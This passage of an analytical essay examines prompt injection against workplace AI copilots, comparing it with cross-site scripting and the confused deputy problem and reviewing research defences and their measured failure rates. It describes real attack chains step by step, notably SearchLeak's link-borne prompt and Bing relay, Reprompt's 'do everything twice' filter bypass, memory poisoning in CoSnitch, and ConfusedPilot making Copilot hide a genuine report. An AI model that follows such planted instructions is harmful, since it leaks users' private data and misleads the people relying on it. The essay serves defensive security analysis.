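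SecAlign instead uses pairs of answers to train the model to prefer answering the user's request over following the planted instruction. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) tested Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained this way, on 2,002 simulated episodes. Every ordinary injection failed, but 11.8% of the attacks designed to wait for a trigger succeeded one turn later, when the planted text was in the conversation history and the user's new message was harmless. Microsoft 365 Copilot also includes the chat history in its context, so this weakness is relevant to workplace copilots.

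### Giving data its own embeddings

*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) builds the label into the model. A model first turns each token into an embedding, a vector that represents it. ASIDE splits the embedding of every data token into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a). The same word therefore has a different embedding in data than in an instruction. The application decides which tokens count as data, so no wording in an email can change the label.

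The method raised separation scores by 12 to 44 percentage points over models that relied on markers and an explanatory prompt. A simple classifier could tell instructions from data perfectly from the start of processing. The average success rate of injections fell from 15% to 5% on one set and from 46% to 28% on another.

ASIDE shows that an LLM's input can carry the distinction that the NCSC describes as missing. Every data token had an unforgeable mark, yet in the second test the models still followed more than a quarter of the planted instructions. A database parser follows a fixed grammar, so engineers can verify that values never alter the structure of the command. An LLM processes instructions and data with the same learned weights, and the data must be able to affect the answer for tasks such as summarising an email. Training can make the model follow instructions in the data less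 often, but nobody has yet shown how to prevent it entirely.

### Classifiers that look for injections

Separate classifiers, such as the Microsoft filter that failed to stop EchoLeak, are easy to add because they leave the main model unchanged.

Injection detectors vary a good deal in accuracy. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) reports a trial in which Qwen3-8B, a small general-purpose model, checked passages for injections. It flagged only 21% to 32% of the attacks, depending on the dataset. It was also supposed to quote the planted text so that software could cut it out, but it often paraphrased, and the software found a match in fewer than 1% of the flagged cases.

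Specialised classifiers do better on familiar attacks, but an attacker can keep rephrasing an instruction. A stricter filter also blocks more legitimate mail.

### Attackers who adapt

Researchers often test a defence against a fixed list of known attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that this shows very little, since a real attacker can study the defence and try again. They assumed an attacker with ample computing power, and some of the 12 defences they tested were meant to stop jailbreaks (attempts by users to get forbidden content out of a model) rather than prompt injection.

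In the researchers' automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposes candidate texts, scores how close each comes to the goal, and uses the promising ones to produce the next batch. The researchers used three kinds of automated search, choosing for each defence the one they expected to work best. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants.

The adaptive search defeated both spotlighting and a related technique that repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, succeeding more than 95% of the time. It raised the attack success rate against Meta-SecAlign from 2% to 96%, and another form of automated search beat StruQ in every case tested. Of four injection classifiers, three let through more than 90% of the attacks, and the fourth, PIGuard, let through 71%. On a selected subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while at least one human participant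 succeeded in every scenario.

MELON, one of the defences, runs the model a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's and raises an alarm if the model makes the same tool call again. The attack search succeeded against MELON 76% of the time without details of this design and 95% of the time with them.

These rates do not predict how often real attacks would succeed. In the classifier tests, for example, the search program received the confidence score after every attempt, which the sender of an email normally cannot see. The tests also differed between defences, so the rates cannot be used to rank them. Still, none of the defences came close to the protection of a parameterised query, which would have blocked SQL injection regardless of the number of attempts.

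Newer defences have held up better. In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) multiply the attention weight of untrusted tokens by a learned factor between 0 and 1 before the model rescales the weights to add up to 100%. If the user's question has a weight of 27% and a planted instruction has 73%, a factor of 0.1 on the untrusted text changes these to 79% and 21%. Attention has many parallel components, called heads, each with its own learned factors, so some heads can still give untrusted text a high weight.

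The researchers then trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for injections that worked. The table gives the highest success rate any of their attacking models achieved.

| Model and defence | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, no added defence | 0% | 97% |
| GPT-OSS-20B with SecAlign | 0% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS-20B with Heads of Security | 0% | 10% |
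| Llama-3.3-70B, no added defence | 16% | 99% |
| Llama-3.3-70B with SecAlign | 5% | 82% |
| Llama-3.3-70B with Heads of Security | 0% | 1% |

The fixed attacks showed no difference between the three versions of GPT-OSS-20B. Heads of Security does not guarantee protection either. An attacker with full access to GPT-OSS-20B's internals still reached a 50% success rate, although this took about three times as much computation as against the undefended model. Shilov and colleagues also found that ASIDE worked poorly with tools, completing only 10% of the tasks in one agent benchmark.

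*SecPO* (2026) instead generates new attacks against the model throughout its training. Nasr and colleagues had noted that only this kind of training gave meaningful robustness in earlier work on image recognition. On average, three adaptive attacks not used in training succeeded 10.5% of the time against the SecPO model, compared with 89.6% against Meta-SecAlign.

### Results for commercial models

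*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the broadest public test of commercial models. Its authors include staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American governments' AI institutes. In a competition run by the security company Gray Swan, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, they had to make the model take a harmful action and, in most scenarios, keep any sign of it out of the final answer.

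Attacks succeeded against every model, with success rates per attempt ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes accumulated at a roughly steady rate over repeated attempts. If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 0.5% chance each time would have a 63% chance of at least one success in 200 attempts. The organisers gave participants more information than a real attacker would usually have, including the conversation so far and the exact action to trigger. They describe the results as an upper bound for attacks within a single turn.

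The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that Gray Swan has repeated the competition with newer models, most recently in August 2026, and names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among its partners. The test that Anthropic commissioned for Claude Code, with no successes in 720 attempts, suggests real progress. But that result is statistically compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.4% per attempt, and this limit applies only to attacks like those in the test. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna resisted all the fixed attacks used by Shilov and colleagues, but an attacking model trained specifically against it succeeded 36% of the time.

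The evidence therefore supports the NCSC's conclusion better than its reasoning. Developers can build a distinction between instructions and data into an LLM. Recent versions make attacks much harder, but they do not guarantee that the distinction will hold for every possible input.

### False statements in the data

Even if a copilot had that guarantee and never carried out an instruction from a retrieved passage, the false notice about the auditors' new address could still cause it to send the accounts to the wrong place while following only the user's request.

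Many of the successful attacks in Nasr and colleagues' tests contained no obvious instruction to disregard the user. One that got past a classifier presented deleting a file as a routine company record-keeping rule.

A parameterised query does not check whether the data it returns is true. If someone stores a false address in a customer's record, a program that sends invoices to the address on record will use it. But the programmer decides in advance which field supplies the address and who may edit it, whereas a copilot may take the address from any passage that seems relevant, whoever wrote it.

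Shilov and colleagues limit their claim to cases where outside content is meant to serve only as data, such as a web page the user wants summarised. Office work often falls outside those cases. An employee may ask a copilot to do what a colleague's email requests, and a model that ignored every instruction in retrieved text couldn't do it. Before a copilot acts on the auditors' new address, a person or system has to establish who could have written it and whether that person may decide where the accounts go, because the grammar of the sentence doesn't show either.

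## Comparison with cross-site scripting

EchoLeak and cross-site scripting (XSS), an attack on websites, both need a victim whose access the attacker can use. In EchoLeak, the victim was an employee. In XSS, the attacker's text reaches the victim through a website they both use, then runs with the victim's access. SQL injection, by contrast, needs only an attacker and a carelessly written program.

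### How a page comes to run a stranger's script

A web page is a text file that mixes prose with markup, such as the tag `<b>` for bold type, and scripts that the browser runs. text/plain's *AI Injection Attacks* (2025) traces cross-site scripting (XSS) to this mixture.

Suppose a company's intranet has a noticeboard that inserts each notice into the page exactly as its author typed it. If a notice contains a script, every reader's browser runs it, because the browser cannot distinguish a colleague's script from the site's own code when both arrive from the same server in the same file. The reader has already signed in, and her browser attaches proof of this to every request it sends to the site. The script can therefore read whatever she can read there and send requests in her name until her session ends.

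This is a stored attack, because the site keeps the hostile text and shows it to everyone who visits. In a reflected attack, the text is in a link. Many sites accept a search term in the address and repeat it on the results page. If the attacker replaces the search term with a script and the site repeats it unchanged, the script runs in the browser of whoever clicks the link. The site stores nothing, so the attacker has to persuade each victim to click.

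### What the web's protections do

A browser labels every document with an origin, made up of the protocol, server name and port number in its address. Under the same-origin policy, a script from one origin cannot read a document from another, so a script on a noticeboard site cannot read a bank statement open in another tab. The policy confines the damage from XSS to one site but does not prevent the attack, because the browser gives an injected script the same origin as the page around it.

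Escaping deals with the injection itself. Before inserting someone's text into a page, the site replaces characters that have a special meaning in markup. For example, `<` becomes `&lt;`, which the browser displays as an angle bracket but does not treat as the start of a tag. A notice containing `<script>` then displays that text instead of running a script. The correct replacements depend on where the text goes, since a quotation mark that is harmless in a paragraph can end an address inside a tag.

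A content security policy, the kind of server list that EchoLeak bypassed, is a second barrier for cases that escaping misses. It can restrict scripts as well as images, and a strict policy also makes the browser ignore scripts written directly into the page unless the site has approved them. Sites have to opt in, and Iqbal (2026) notes in *What It Is, Not What It Says* that adoption has been slow and incomplete.

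XSS remains common although its remedies are well known. Microsoft engineers first described it in January 2000, according to Dark Reading's *Security 101*, and it ranked first in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), as it had the year before. Microsoft (2025) reported dealing with more than 970 cases in about 18 months. In a later post, Microsoft (2026) blamed partial measures that treat symptoms, and said that protection succeeds only when a site treats untrusted data as data at every step of building the page. A large site inserts text in many places, and failing to protect one of them can leave the site vulnerable.

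### The planted email as a stored script

EchoLeak corresponds closely to the stored form:

| XSS on the noticeboard | EchoLeak |
|---|---|
| A notice containing a script | An email containing instructions |
| The server that pastes the notice into a page | The orchestrator that puts the email into the context |
| The browser, which runs scripts | The model, which follows instructions |
| The reader's session | The employee's permissions |

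In both cross-site scripting and the email attack on Copilot, the attacker leaves text in place and waits for the victim to do something ordinary. The email is less certain to work, because Copilot has to retrieve it first.

*Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) describes how the security company Trail of Bits tested the comparison on browsers with built-in AI agents. The testers sent a user an Instagram message containing malicious instructions. When the user asked for a summary of the page or of the latest message, the agent followed the instructions and leaked contact names or snippets of other messages. Trail of Bits does not name the browsers because their makers declined to coordinate disclosure, so nobody else can easily check the results.

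A planted email can reach further than the comparison suggests. The same-origin policy confines a script on the noticeboard to that site, whereas the EchoLeak email could draw on mail, files and chats, which a company might otherwise keep in separate applications. Trail of Bits also made an agent fetch data from one site on instructions from another. It likens this to cross-site request forgery (CSRF), in which a hostile page makes the browser send a request to a site where the user is signed in. The agent attack is worse than ordinary CSRF because the agent read the reply and passed it on, whereas the same-origin policy normally stops the hostile page from reading it.

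### Prompts carried in a link

In 2026 the data security company Varonis published three attacks, similar to reflected XSS, on Microsoft's assistants. Each starts with a link to a genuine Microsoft site, and the link's URL contains a prompt that runs in the victim's signed-in session.

Varonis' *Reprompt* (January 2026) describes an attack on Copilot Personal, the consumer version. The attack began with a link containing a prompt that told Copilot to fetch a web address with the user's personal data in it. A safeguard removed such data only from the first request, so the researchers bypassed it by telling Copilot to do everything twice. The attacker's server answered each request with further instructions, which Copilot followed even if the victim closed the tab. The attack therefore continued as indirect prompt injection, and the link didn't reveal what data the attacker would eventually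 take.

CoSnitch, disclosed in August, also affected Copilot Personal. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) explains that a prompt in the address normally only filled in the text box and the user had to press Enter, but a second, undocumented setting made it run at once. The researchers found this setting in Copilot's answer about why a link could not run a prompt automatically. Their prompt made Copilot search the victim's connected Gmail account and fetch an address containing the result. According to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot*, Microsoft learnt of the flaw in December 2025 and repaired it on its own servers in mid-August. Varonis has seen no sign that anyone misused it.

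CoSnitch also had a stored component. When a user asked for a summary of a hostile web page, hidden text on the page could make Copilot save the attacker's instructions to its long-term memory. Copilot then used them in later conversations until the user found and deleted them.

The Hacker News attributes Reprompt to the AI system's inability to distinguish instructions the user enters from those that arrive in a request. This fairly describes the whole product, but the model could hardly have made the distinction, because the application had already put the attacker's text in the place reserved for the user's input. Even a model that perfectly separated instructions from data would have followed it. In this respect the attacks resemble CSRF more than XSS, and the conventional remedy is to show the prompt and wait for the user to submit it.

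### SearchLeak, step by step

The June attack, SearchLeak, reached a workplace product. Taler (2026), in *SearchLeak*, describes how Varonis used it against Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search, which searches a company's mail, meetings and files:

1. The attacker sends an employee a link to Microsoft's search page, with instructions where the search terms would normally go.
2. The employee clicks. Copilot carries out the instructions, searches her mailbox and picks out the title of an email, which might contain a security code.
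3. Copilot writes an answer containing an image, with the title inside the image's address. Microsoft's safeguard would have made the browser show the image tag as plain text, but it acted only on the finished answer. Copilot displays answers as it generates them, so the browser had already requested the image.
4. The content security policy would not let the browser contact the attacker's server, but it allowed Bing. Bing's image search accepts the address of a picture and fetches it. The browser contacted Bing, and Bing contacted the attacker's server using an address that contained the email title.

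Two parts of this chain are ordinary web bugs. The late safeguard is a race condition, an error whose outcome depends on which of two events happens first. The relay through Bing is a server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets someone else's server to send a request. The Teams relay in EchoLeak worked much the same way.

Taler calls the prompt in the address the "AI-native piece". Ordinary search pages also run a query straight from a link, which is usually harmless because the query can only search and only the user sees the results. A query to Copilot could tell it to search, choose among the results and build an address from them, so the sender of the link was in effect supplying a short program to run on the employee's data.

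### Would fixing the web bugs have been enough?

Taler says that every link in the SearchLeak chain was necessary, so Microsoft could have stopped the attack by making each fragment of the answer safe before displaying it, or by closing the relay. Both are conventional repairs that engineers know how to test. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers and that there was no evidence of malicious use, but does not specify which part of the chain the company changed.

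The two repairs would not have prevented similar leaks. Closing the Teams relay after EchoLeak left open a relay through Bing, which Varonis found about a year later. Reprompt and CoSnitch needed no relay or display error, because Copilot Personal could fetch web pages itself and the attackers used that feature. Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026), on a similar flaw in Atlassian's assistant, argues that blocking one exit does not eliminate the risk because attackers look for another. Varonis sells data protection, but EchoLeak and the company's own three attacks on Copilot support the argument. Even with every exit closed, the person who wrote the link would still choose what the employee saw in reply.

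Fixing only the prompt in the link would have been just as incomplete, because an attacker who planted an email like EchoLeak's might have used the same display error and Bing relay without needing anyone to click.

### Prose has nothing to escape

Escaping works on a copilot's output because the answer becomes part of a web page, whose markup has a fixed grammar. Taler therefore recommends sanitising answers as the browser displays them. Escaping the input does not help. The EchoLeak email was written in ordinary English, so replacing its angle brackets would not have changed its meaning.

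Iqbal describes the result as a form of XSS that sanitising cannot catch. Plain text passes the filter because it contains no script, but the agent that reads it may then do what the filter would have stopped a script from doing.

The history of XSS is discouraging because developers have had a reliable defence against malicious scripts in web pages for decades and still forget to apply it. They have no equivalent defence against a hostile email that a copilot retrieves, and the copilot's answer still passes through a web page where XSS is possible.

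### What happens to origins in the context

When an agent reads a web page as one block of text, the same-origin policy no longer separates the site's own content from an advertiser's. The agent has the user's authority on every site she is signed in to, and it can act on a sentence from any of those sites.

A browser assigns an origin to a whole document, not to each passage in it, and a script that a site loads from another company runs with the site's origin. Iqbal examined 1,270 real web pages and found that, of the elements outside companies had created or changed, the browser attributed 58.7% to the site itself. A copilot's context resembles a single document assembled from a mailbox, a file store and a chat system, so the web's same-origin policy would have no boundary to enforce inside it.

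Developers can put labels into the model, as ASIDE does. Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, point out that a standard transformer's attention scores depend only on the tokens' content. They add a term for their sources:

score(i, j) = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d + B(source of i, source of j)

The first part is the usual comparison of two vectors of length d, one for the attending token and one for the token it attends to. B is a learned table with an entry for each pair of sources. The sources are the system instructions, the model's own earlier words, the user or other trusted data, and untrusted data. Training starts with large negative values in the entries where the model's or user's words attend to untrusted data, which sharply reduces the untrusted data's influence.

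The researchers report attack success rates near zero, but their training examples are easier than the task a copilot faces. In each attack example, they labelled only the planted instruction as untrusted and treated the surrounding text as trusted. A copilot receives a hostile email with no indication of which sentence to label. It could label the whole email untrusted, as Zhang and colleagues suggest for external content, but the model might then give the email too little attention to summarise it properly.

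The labels also rank sources by how far the model should obey them, but do not record who may read what. Confidential advice from the company's outside lawyers would get the same label as an attacker's email, and the model would have no indication that the attacker must not receive the advice.

### A same-origin policy for two passages

Trail of Bits proposes extending the same-origin policy to agents by keeping a list of the origins of everything in the context. If the list is empty, the agent may send requests anywhere. If it contains one origin, the agent may contact only that origin. If it contains several, the agent may not send any requests, because nobody can determine which origin influenced the output.

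Trail of Bits counts every file as a separate origin. If a copilot did the same with emails, almost any workplace question would put several origins in the context. The copilot could still show an answer, and the EchoLeak image would not load, but the copilot could not look anything up or send a message afterwards. *ROPE* (2026), which describes an origin-based policy for agents' actions, notes that excluding outside sources blocks tasks that legitimately need information from them. Treating the whole mailbox as one origin would avoid this problem, but it would not separate the attacker's email from the employee's private messages.

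Iqbal instead separates the passages. His system, INTACT, shows the model one element of a web page at a time, and ordinary code limits each resulting action to what that element can do. The text of an advertisement therefore cannot make the agent press the site's payment button. On 1,091 real pages with planted attacks, 12.8% of attacks got through INTACT's planning stage, compared with 73.1% for a conventional planner. The attacks that got through INTACT's planning stage led at most to a request for the user's consent. The isolation disrupted 3.7% of tasks.

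In those tasks the agent operates a page, and it can often decide about one button without reading the rest. But a copilot asked to compare three suppliers has to read their emails together. INTACT also trusts whatever the site's own server delivers, and a mail service delivers messages from strangers and managers from the same server.

A rule for copilots would therefore have to consider authors and readers, not servers. Let W(p) be the set of people who could have written or altered passage p, and R(q) the set of people allowed to read passage q. To match the stricter definition of a scope violation, the rule would be:

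p may freely influence what happens to q only if everyone in W(p) is also in R(q)

In the parental-leave example, the benefits adviser wrote one email, and only the employee and her manager may read the message about her due date. Because the adviser may not read that message, the adviser's email may not influence how the message is used. The employee's message may influence how the adviser's email is used, because she is allowed to read that email. The result depends on which passage influences the other, whereas the web's same-origin test gives the same result in either direction.

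When a pair fails this test, the copilot could process the passages in separate model calls, much as a browser keeps two sites apart. It could also process them together and release the result only to people who may read both:

permitted readers of the result = R(p) ∩ R(q)

Only the employee may read both the adviser's email and her own message, so the answer may appear only on her screen. A request to the adviser's server would break this rule, whether it went directly or through Teams or Bing.

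The rule would need exceptions. A customer is not allowed to read the company's price list, so the copilot could not use the list in a reply to the customer, even to quote the £400 the salesperson wants to offer. On the web, servers make such exceptions through cross-origin resource sharing, which lets a server name the other origins that may read its data. A copilot would need someone with the authority to release the £400 figure while withholding the £310 minimum.

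Restricting who can read an answer also does not protect it from manipulation. If a supplier's email makes the copilot omit an internal memo about late deliveries, the answer still goes only to the employee, who is allowed to read both the email and the memo. Preventing this would require controlling how the email affects the answer as well as who receives it.

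## Comparison with the confused deputy

SQL injection and cross-site scripting show how an attacker's text comes to act as a command, but are less useful for showing whose permissions the command uses. A confused deputy is a program that a less privileged party tricks into misusing its authority. David C of the NCSC thinks this concept, which is older than the web, is a better way to understand prompt injection than SQL injection is.

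### Hardy's compiler

The term comes from an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Norm Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, describes what happened about eleven years earlier:

1. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates a programmer's code into a form the machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. The company wanted the compiler to record which language features customers used, in a statistics file in the same directory.
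2. Staff therefore gave the compiler a licence to write to any file in SYSX. Customers had no such right.
3. The compiler also let customers name a file to receive optional debugging output.
4. SYSX happened to contain the company's billing file. A customer learnt its name and gave it as the name of the output file.
5. The compiler asked the operating system to open the file. The operating system saw the compiler's licence and agreed, and the compiler wrote debugging output over the billing records.

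Hardy considers and rejects the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse names in other directories, but customers had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse names in SYSX, but some people were authorized to write there. Blocking only the billing file would leave other sensitive files exposed. The code that wrote the debugging output had been correct until someone gave the compiler its licence.

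Hardy traces the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority, the customer and the licence. The compiler was supposed to use the customer's rights for the debugging output and its own for the statistics, but it could not specify to the operating system which it was using. Tymshare added a system call that let a program "switch hats", or choose which authority to use. Under the customer's authority, the compiler would have failed to open the billing file. But some programs needed more than two hats, and resources other than files also needed protection.

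Hardy attributes the problem to the separation between naming a file and having the right to write to it. The customer supplied the file's name, but the right to write to it came from the compiler's licence. He proposes capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that both name a resource and grant the right to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would give it another for the output file. A customer who knew the billing file's name but had no capability for it could not make the compiler write there. Hardy reports that capability systems were usually smaller than equivalent systems based on access lists, though his employer, Key Logic, had built a capability system.

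### Cross-site request forgery

A browser can also be a confused deputy. Suppose an employee has signed in to her company's site for booking leave, and the site has given her browser a cookie, a short piece of text that identifies her session. She then opens a hostile page, where a script submits a form to the leave site to cancel her holiday. The browser attaches her cookie, so the site cancels the holiday as if she had asked. This attack is called cross-site request forgery (CSRF), and Trail of Bits compared one of its attacks on browser agents to it.

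The attack works because browsers traditionally attach a site's cookies to every request to that site, whoever caused the request. W3C, the web standards body, calls this "ambient authority". Waterken's *The Confused Deputy rides again!* compares the browser to Hardy's compiler because the browser acts for both its user and the pages she visits, and cannot specify whose wishes a request represents. *ACLs don't* argues more generally that access lists cannot produce correct decisions when more than two parties are involved, because the necessary information is lost as messages pass between them. For example, the employee's cookie does not show the leave site that a hostile page played a part in the request.

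A common fix is to put an unguessable secret in the site's own form and reject any request without it. The same-origin policy stops the hostile page from reading the secret, so the page cannot forge a valid request. The sender has to present the authority explicitly, as with a capability.

A site can also tell the browser not to attach a cookie to requests that other sites start. IETF's *Cookies* (2024), a draft of the technical standard, calls the strict form of this rule a robust defence but warns that it breaks some ordinary links. A user who clicks a link in her webmail to a project page may get an error because the browser withholds the cookie that would let her in. The draft suggests using separate cookies for reading and for making changes, and applying the strict rule only to the cookie for changes.

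The table sets EchoLeak beside both cases.

| | Hardy's compiler | CSRF | EchoLeak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deputy | The compiler | The browser | Copilot |
| Caller | A customer | The employee opening a page | The employee asking a question |
| Attacker | The same customer | The author of the page | The sender of an email |
| Authority | Licence to write in SYSX | The employee's session on the leave site | The employee's access to mail, files and chats |
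| Confused designation | The billing file, named as the output file | The leave site, named as the form's destination | The attacker's server, named in an image address |
| Remedy | Capabilities | Secret tokens and restricted cookies | No complete remedy |

### Aim's comparison with a setuid program

Ravia compares the model in EchoLeak to a setuid program on Unix. A Unix program normally runs with the rights of the person who starts it, but a setuid program runs with its owner's rights. The usual example is the program for changing a password, which has to update a file that only the administrator may write to. A flaw in that program may let any user act as the administrator. In Ravia's comparison, the email is like a program with few rights that uses the model to reach privileged resources.

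The confused deputy comparison captures the difference in rights between the email's sender and the copilot, but it gets the caller wrong. A person attacking a setuid program starts it and gains someone else's rights, whereas Copilot is started by the employee and has only her rights. In this respect Copilot resembles an ordinary program that opens a hostile file.

A setuid program can also temporarily give up its owner's rights and act as the person who started it, much like Hardy's compiler after the repair. Copilot has no second set of rights to switch to, because the sender of an outside email usually has no account in the company. David C mentions a rule that would supply one, from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which an LLM's privileges drop to those of the person whose text it is processing. In the parental leave example, the rule would stop Copilot from opening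 the employee's message to her manager once it had read the benefits adviser's email. The same restriction would prevent an attacker's email from exposing private data, provided none was already in the context. But Copilot could no longer use both the adviser's email and the employee's due date in one answer.

Researchers disagree on whether a copilot with only its user's permissions can be a confused deputy. In *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, Siu, He and colleagues (2026) reserve the term for an agent that accesses something its user is not allowed to access, such as a salary database that only the agent can read. By that definition, Copilot is never a confused deputy as long as its permission check works. EchoLeak would be an indirect prompt injection that also breaks what they call data isolation, the rule that data may go only where permissions allow.

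*LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey, uses "confused deputy" more broadly, for any agent that an attacker induces to misuse its user's privileges. This seems closer to Hardy's idea, because the attacker who gains from the confusion still lacks the authority. But it also includes cases that differ from his in ways that affect the repair.

### An attacker who writes data instead of calling

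Hardy's attacker ran the compiler himself, whereas the EchoLeak attacker never used Copilot and only wrote text that Copilot later read. This indirect form of attack is not new, since the author of a hostile web page doesn't operate the victim's browser either.

Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016), give a formal definition that doesn't depend on who made the call. Let V(r, a) be the value left in a protected resource r after the deputy has run with the attacker's input a. Let D(r) be the set of values that the attacker could have written to r without the deputy. The deputy is safe if, for every r and every a,

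V(r, a) = V(r, a′) for every other input a′, or V(r, a) is in D(r)

Under this definition, a deputy is not confused if the attacker either has no effect on the resource or could have had the same effect without the deputy. Hardy's compiler meets neither condition, because the contents of the billing file depended on what the customer submitted and the customer could not have written to the file directly. Like the stricter definition of a scope violation, this one compares what happens under different versions of the untrusted input.

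Rajani and colleagues then prove that capabilities do not stop every such attack. Capabilities work when the attacker tells the deputy which resource to use, as Hardy's customer did, but fail when the attacker influences how the deputy uses the right capability, which it already holds. One example is a web server that copies a visitor's text into a database only the server may change. The server needs its capability for the database, so the visitor can corrupt the contents without naming the database.

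EchoLeak combined both kinds of influence. The email included the address of the attacker's server. A capability system could have stopped Copilot from contacting that server, because neither the employee's question nor an address in an email would have given Copilot the capability to do so. But the attacker only had to describe the kind of private data he wanted, without naming it, and the model found it. Hardy's customer had to learn the name of the billing file.

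A capability could also protect the company accounts from the false notice about the auditors' new address. If the employee chose the auditors from her address book, Copilot would receive a capability for that contact alone and could not send the accounts elsewhere. But she would have to choose the recipient herself, which is part of the work she wanted to delegate. And an outsider's email could still influence what Copilot wrote to the auditors.

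*ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) had already demonstrated this second kind of influence on Microsoft 365 Copilot, with an employee as the attacker. In its example, a saleswoman put a false report in a shared drive, hoping that a director would close a profitable region. The false figures alone did not work, because Copilot also presented the genuine report and linked to both. The attack succeeded when her document included a line saying that it took precedence over other documents, which made Copilot leave out the genuine report. Another line stopped Copilot from citing sources. Copilot therefore hid a colleague's report from the director, which the saleswoman had no permission to do herself.

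For attacks like these, Rajani and colleagues use provenance tracking. The system labels each value with the least trusted source that could have influenced it, and refuses to write a value with a low label to a protected resource. If the labels also account for which branches the program takes, the system prevents every confused deputy attack in the small programming language they study. Their proofs cover only writes, and a program may read anything for which it has a capability, so the results do not directly cover the theft of a mailbox's contents.

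They also need an exception for influence that the programmer intends. In their version of the compiler story, the customer's bill rightly depends on the customer's own code, so the programmer can mark the billing step as one that deliberately acts on a customer's input. Copilot's reply to the customer who asks about 200 desks has no separate step to mark, because a single model call handles both the price he may see and the minimum that must be kept from him.

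### A deputy that cannot tell whose request it is serving

David C argues for a second difference, that developers can mitigate the problem in a classical confused deputy but not in an LLM, which he therefore calls an "inherently confusable deputy."

Hardy's account partly supports this. The compiler had no way to indicate to the operating system whose authority it was using. But one part of its code wrote the statistics and another wrote the debugging output, so its programmers knew which authority each part needed and could specify it there. An LLM has no such separate parts, because every word of its answer depends on the whole context. A developer could give the model a command for switching authorities, but the attacker's email would then influence when the model used it.

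Still, another component can make the check that a confused deputy cannot. A browser cannot judge whether the employee wants to cancel her holiday, but CSRF tokens work because the leave site checks the request. A copilot's orchestrator has the source of each passage because it fetched the passages. That information is lost when it joins them into one text, much as *ACLs don't* describes for messages between programs. A developer could keep a record of the sources outside the model and have ordinary code check it before anything leaves the system. David C himself recommends safeguards outside the LLM that constrain what the system can do.

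The copilot is still a confused deputy, but it is harder to fix. A browser request usually starts on one identifiable page. An answer from Copilot may draw on four passages by four authors, and code that cannot tell which passages shaped the answer has to assume that they all did. CaMeL, a design from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, tries to narrow that assumption by tracking capabilities for individual values.

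Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) write in *Silent Egress* that in a traditional confused deputy, it is unclear which principal the program serves, a principal being a person or program on whose behalf it acts. With an LLM agent, they write, it is unclear what the principal intended. On this view, the agent works for the user throughout but is wrong about what she wants.

Lan and colleagues gave an agent a secret and asked it to summarise a web page. Planted instructions in the page's title, description or other text told the agent to send the secret to an outside server. The agent did so in about 89% of 480 runs, and checks on the final answer missed 95% of the successful attacks. The agent used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, so the rate is weak evidence about current commercial copilots. The experiment also measured leaks without testing where the ambiguity lies. Lan and colleagues attribute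 the leak to the agent's inability to distinguish the user's request from instructions in the page, which sounds like confusion between principals after all.

The auditors' address is a better example of their point. When the employee refers to "the auditors", Copilot has to determine whether she means the firm she has always used or the address in the latest email. Even perfect knowledge of who wrote each passage would only show that the new address came from an outsider, not which one she meant.

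Siu and colleagues face the same difficulty. In one example, a user asks a cooking assistant to order ingredients, and the recipe page contains an instruction to use a particular payment card. They class this as a violation because only the user may choose the card, even though the purchase serves her request. But their combined formula skips the check on an instruction's source whenever the resulting action serves the user's request, so it would miss this attack unless it had a description of the user's intention detailed enough to include her choice of card.

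### Private data that is already in the context

The operating system could have refused when the compiler tried to open the billing file. In EchoLeak, there was no comparable point at which to block access, because Copilot's search had already opened the employee's private items, with her permission, before the model read the attacker's email. Capabilities for reading would not have helped, because she would willingly have given Copilot the ones it needed to answer her.

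Copilot still had authority to misuse, because it could release data by writing an answer that the user's browser acted on. Hardy's compiler also did its damage by writing. EchoLeak is therefore still a confused deputy attack if one considers the release of the data rather than its retrieval. Preventing it would require a check, at the moment of release, on who may read the data, and file permissions do not provide one.

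Some attacks on copilots don't rely on data already in the model's context. In SearchLeak, the attacker used the prompt in the link to tell Copilot what to look for, and so controlled both what it read and what it released. This is much closer to Hardy's example, in which the customer supplies the name of a file. An agent that can open more items while it works is exposed in the same way, but the surrounding software has a chance to refuse each new request.

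### Offering a tool and authorising a call

Whether the surrounding software uses that chance is the subject of an audit from June 2026. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined three sets of publicly available code for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. (The Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting assistants to tools, has a separate confused deputy problem at sign-in.)

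The "capability gates" of the title control which tools the model can choose from, and are not capabilities in Hardy's sense. A developer who offers an agent a refund tool has decided that the agent may make refunds, but not that it may refund £5,000 to a particular account. Authorising the call means checking the amount and the account. Checking their format is not enough, because an attacker's account number has the same format as a customer's.

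Mellafe Zuvic read fixed versions of the code and asked whether, after the model proposes a call, a deterministic check examines the values and blocks the call unless a policy allows it. All three limited which tools were available, but none made this check by default:

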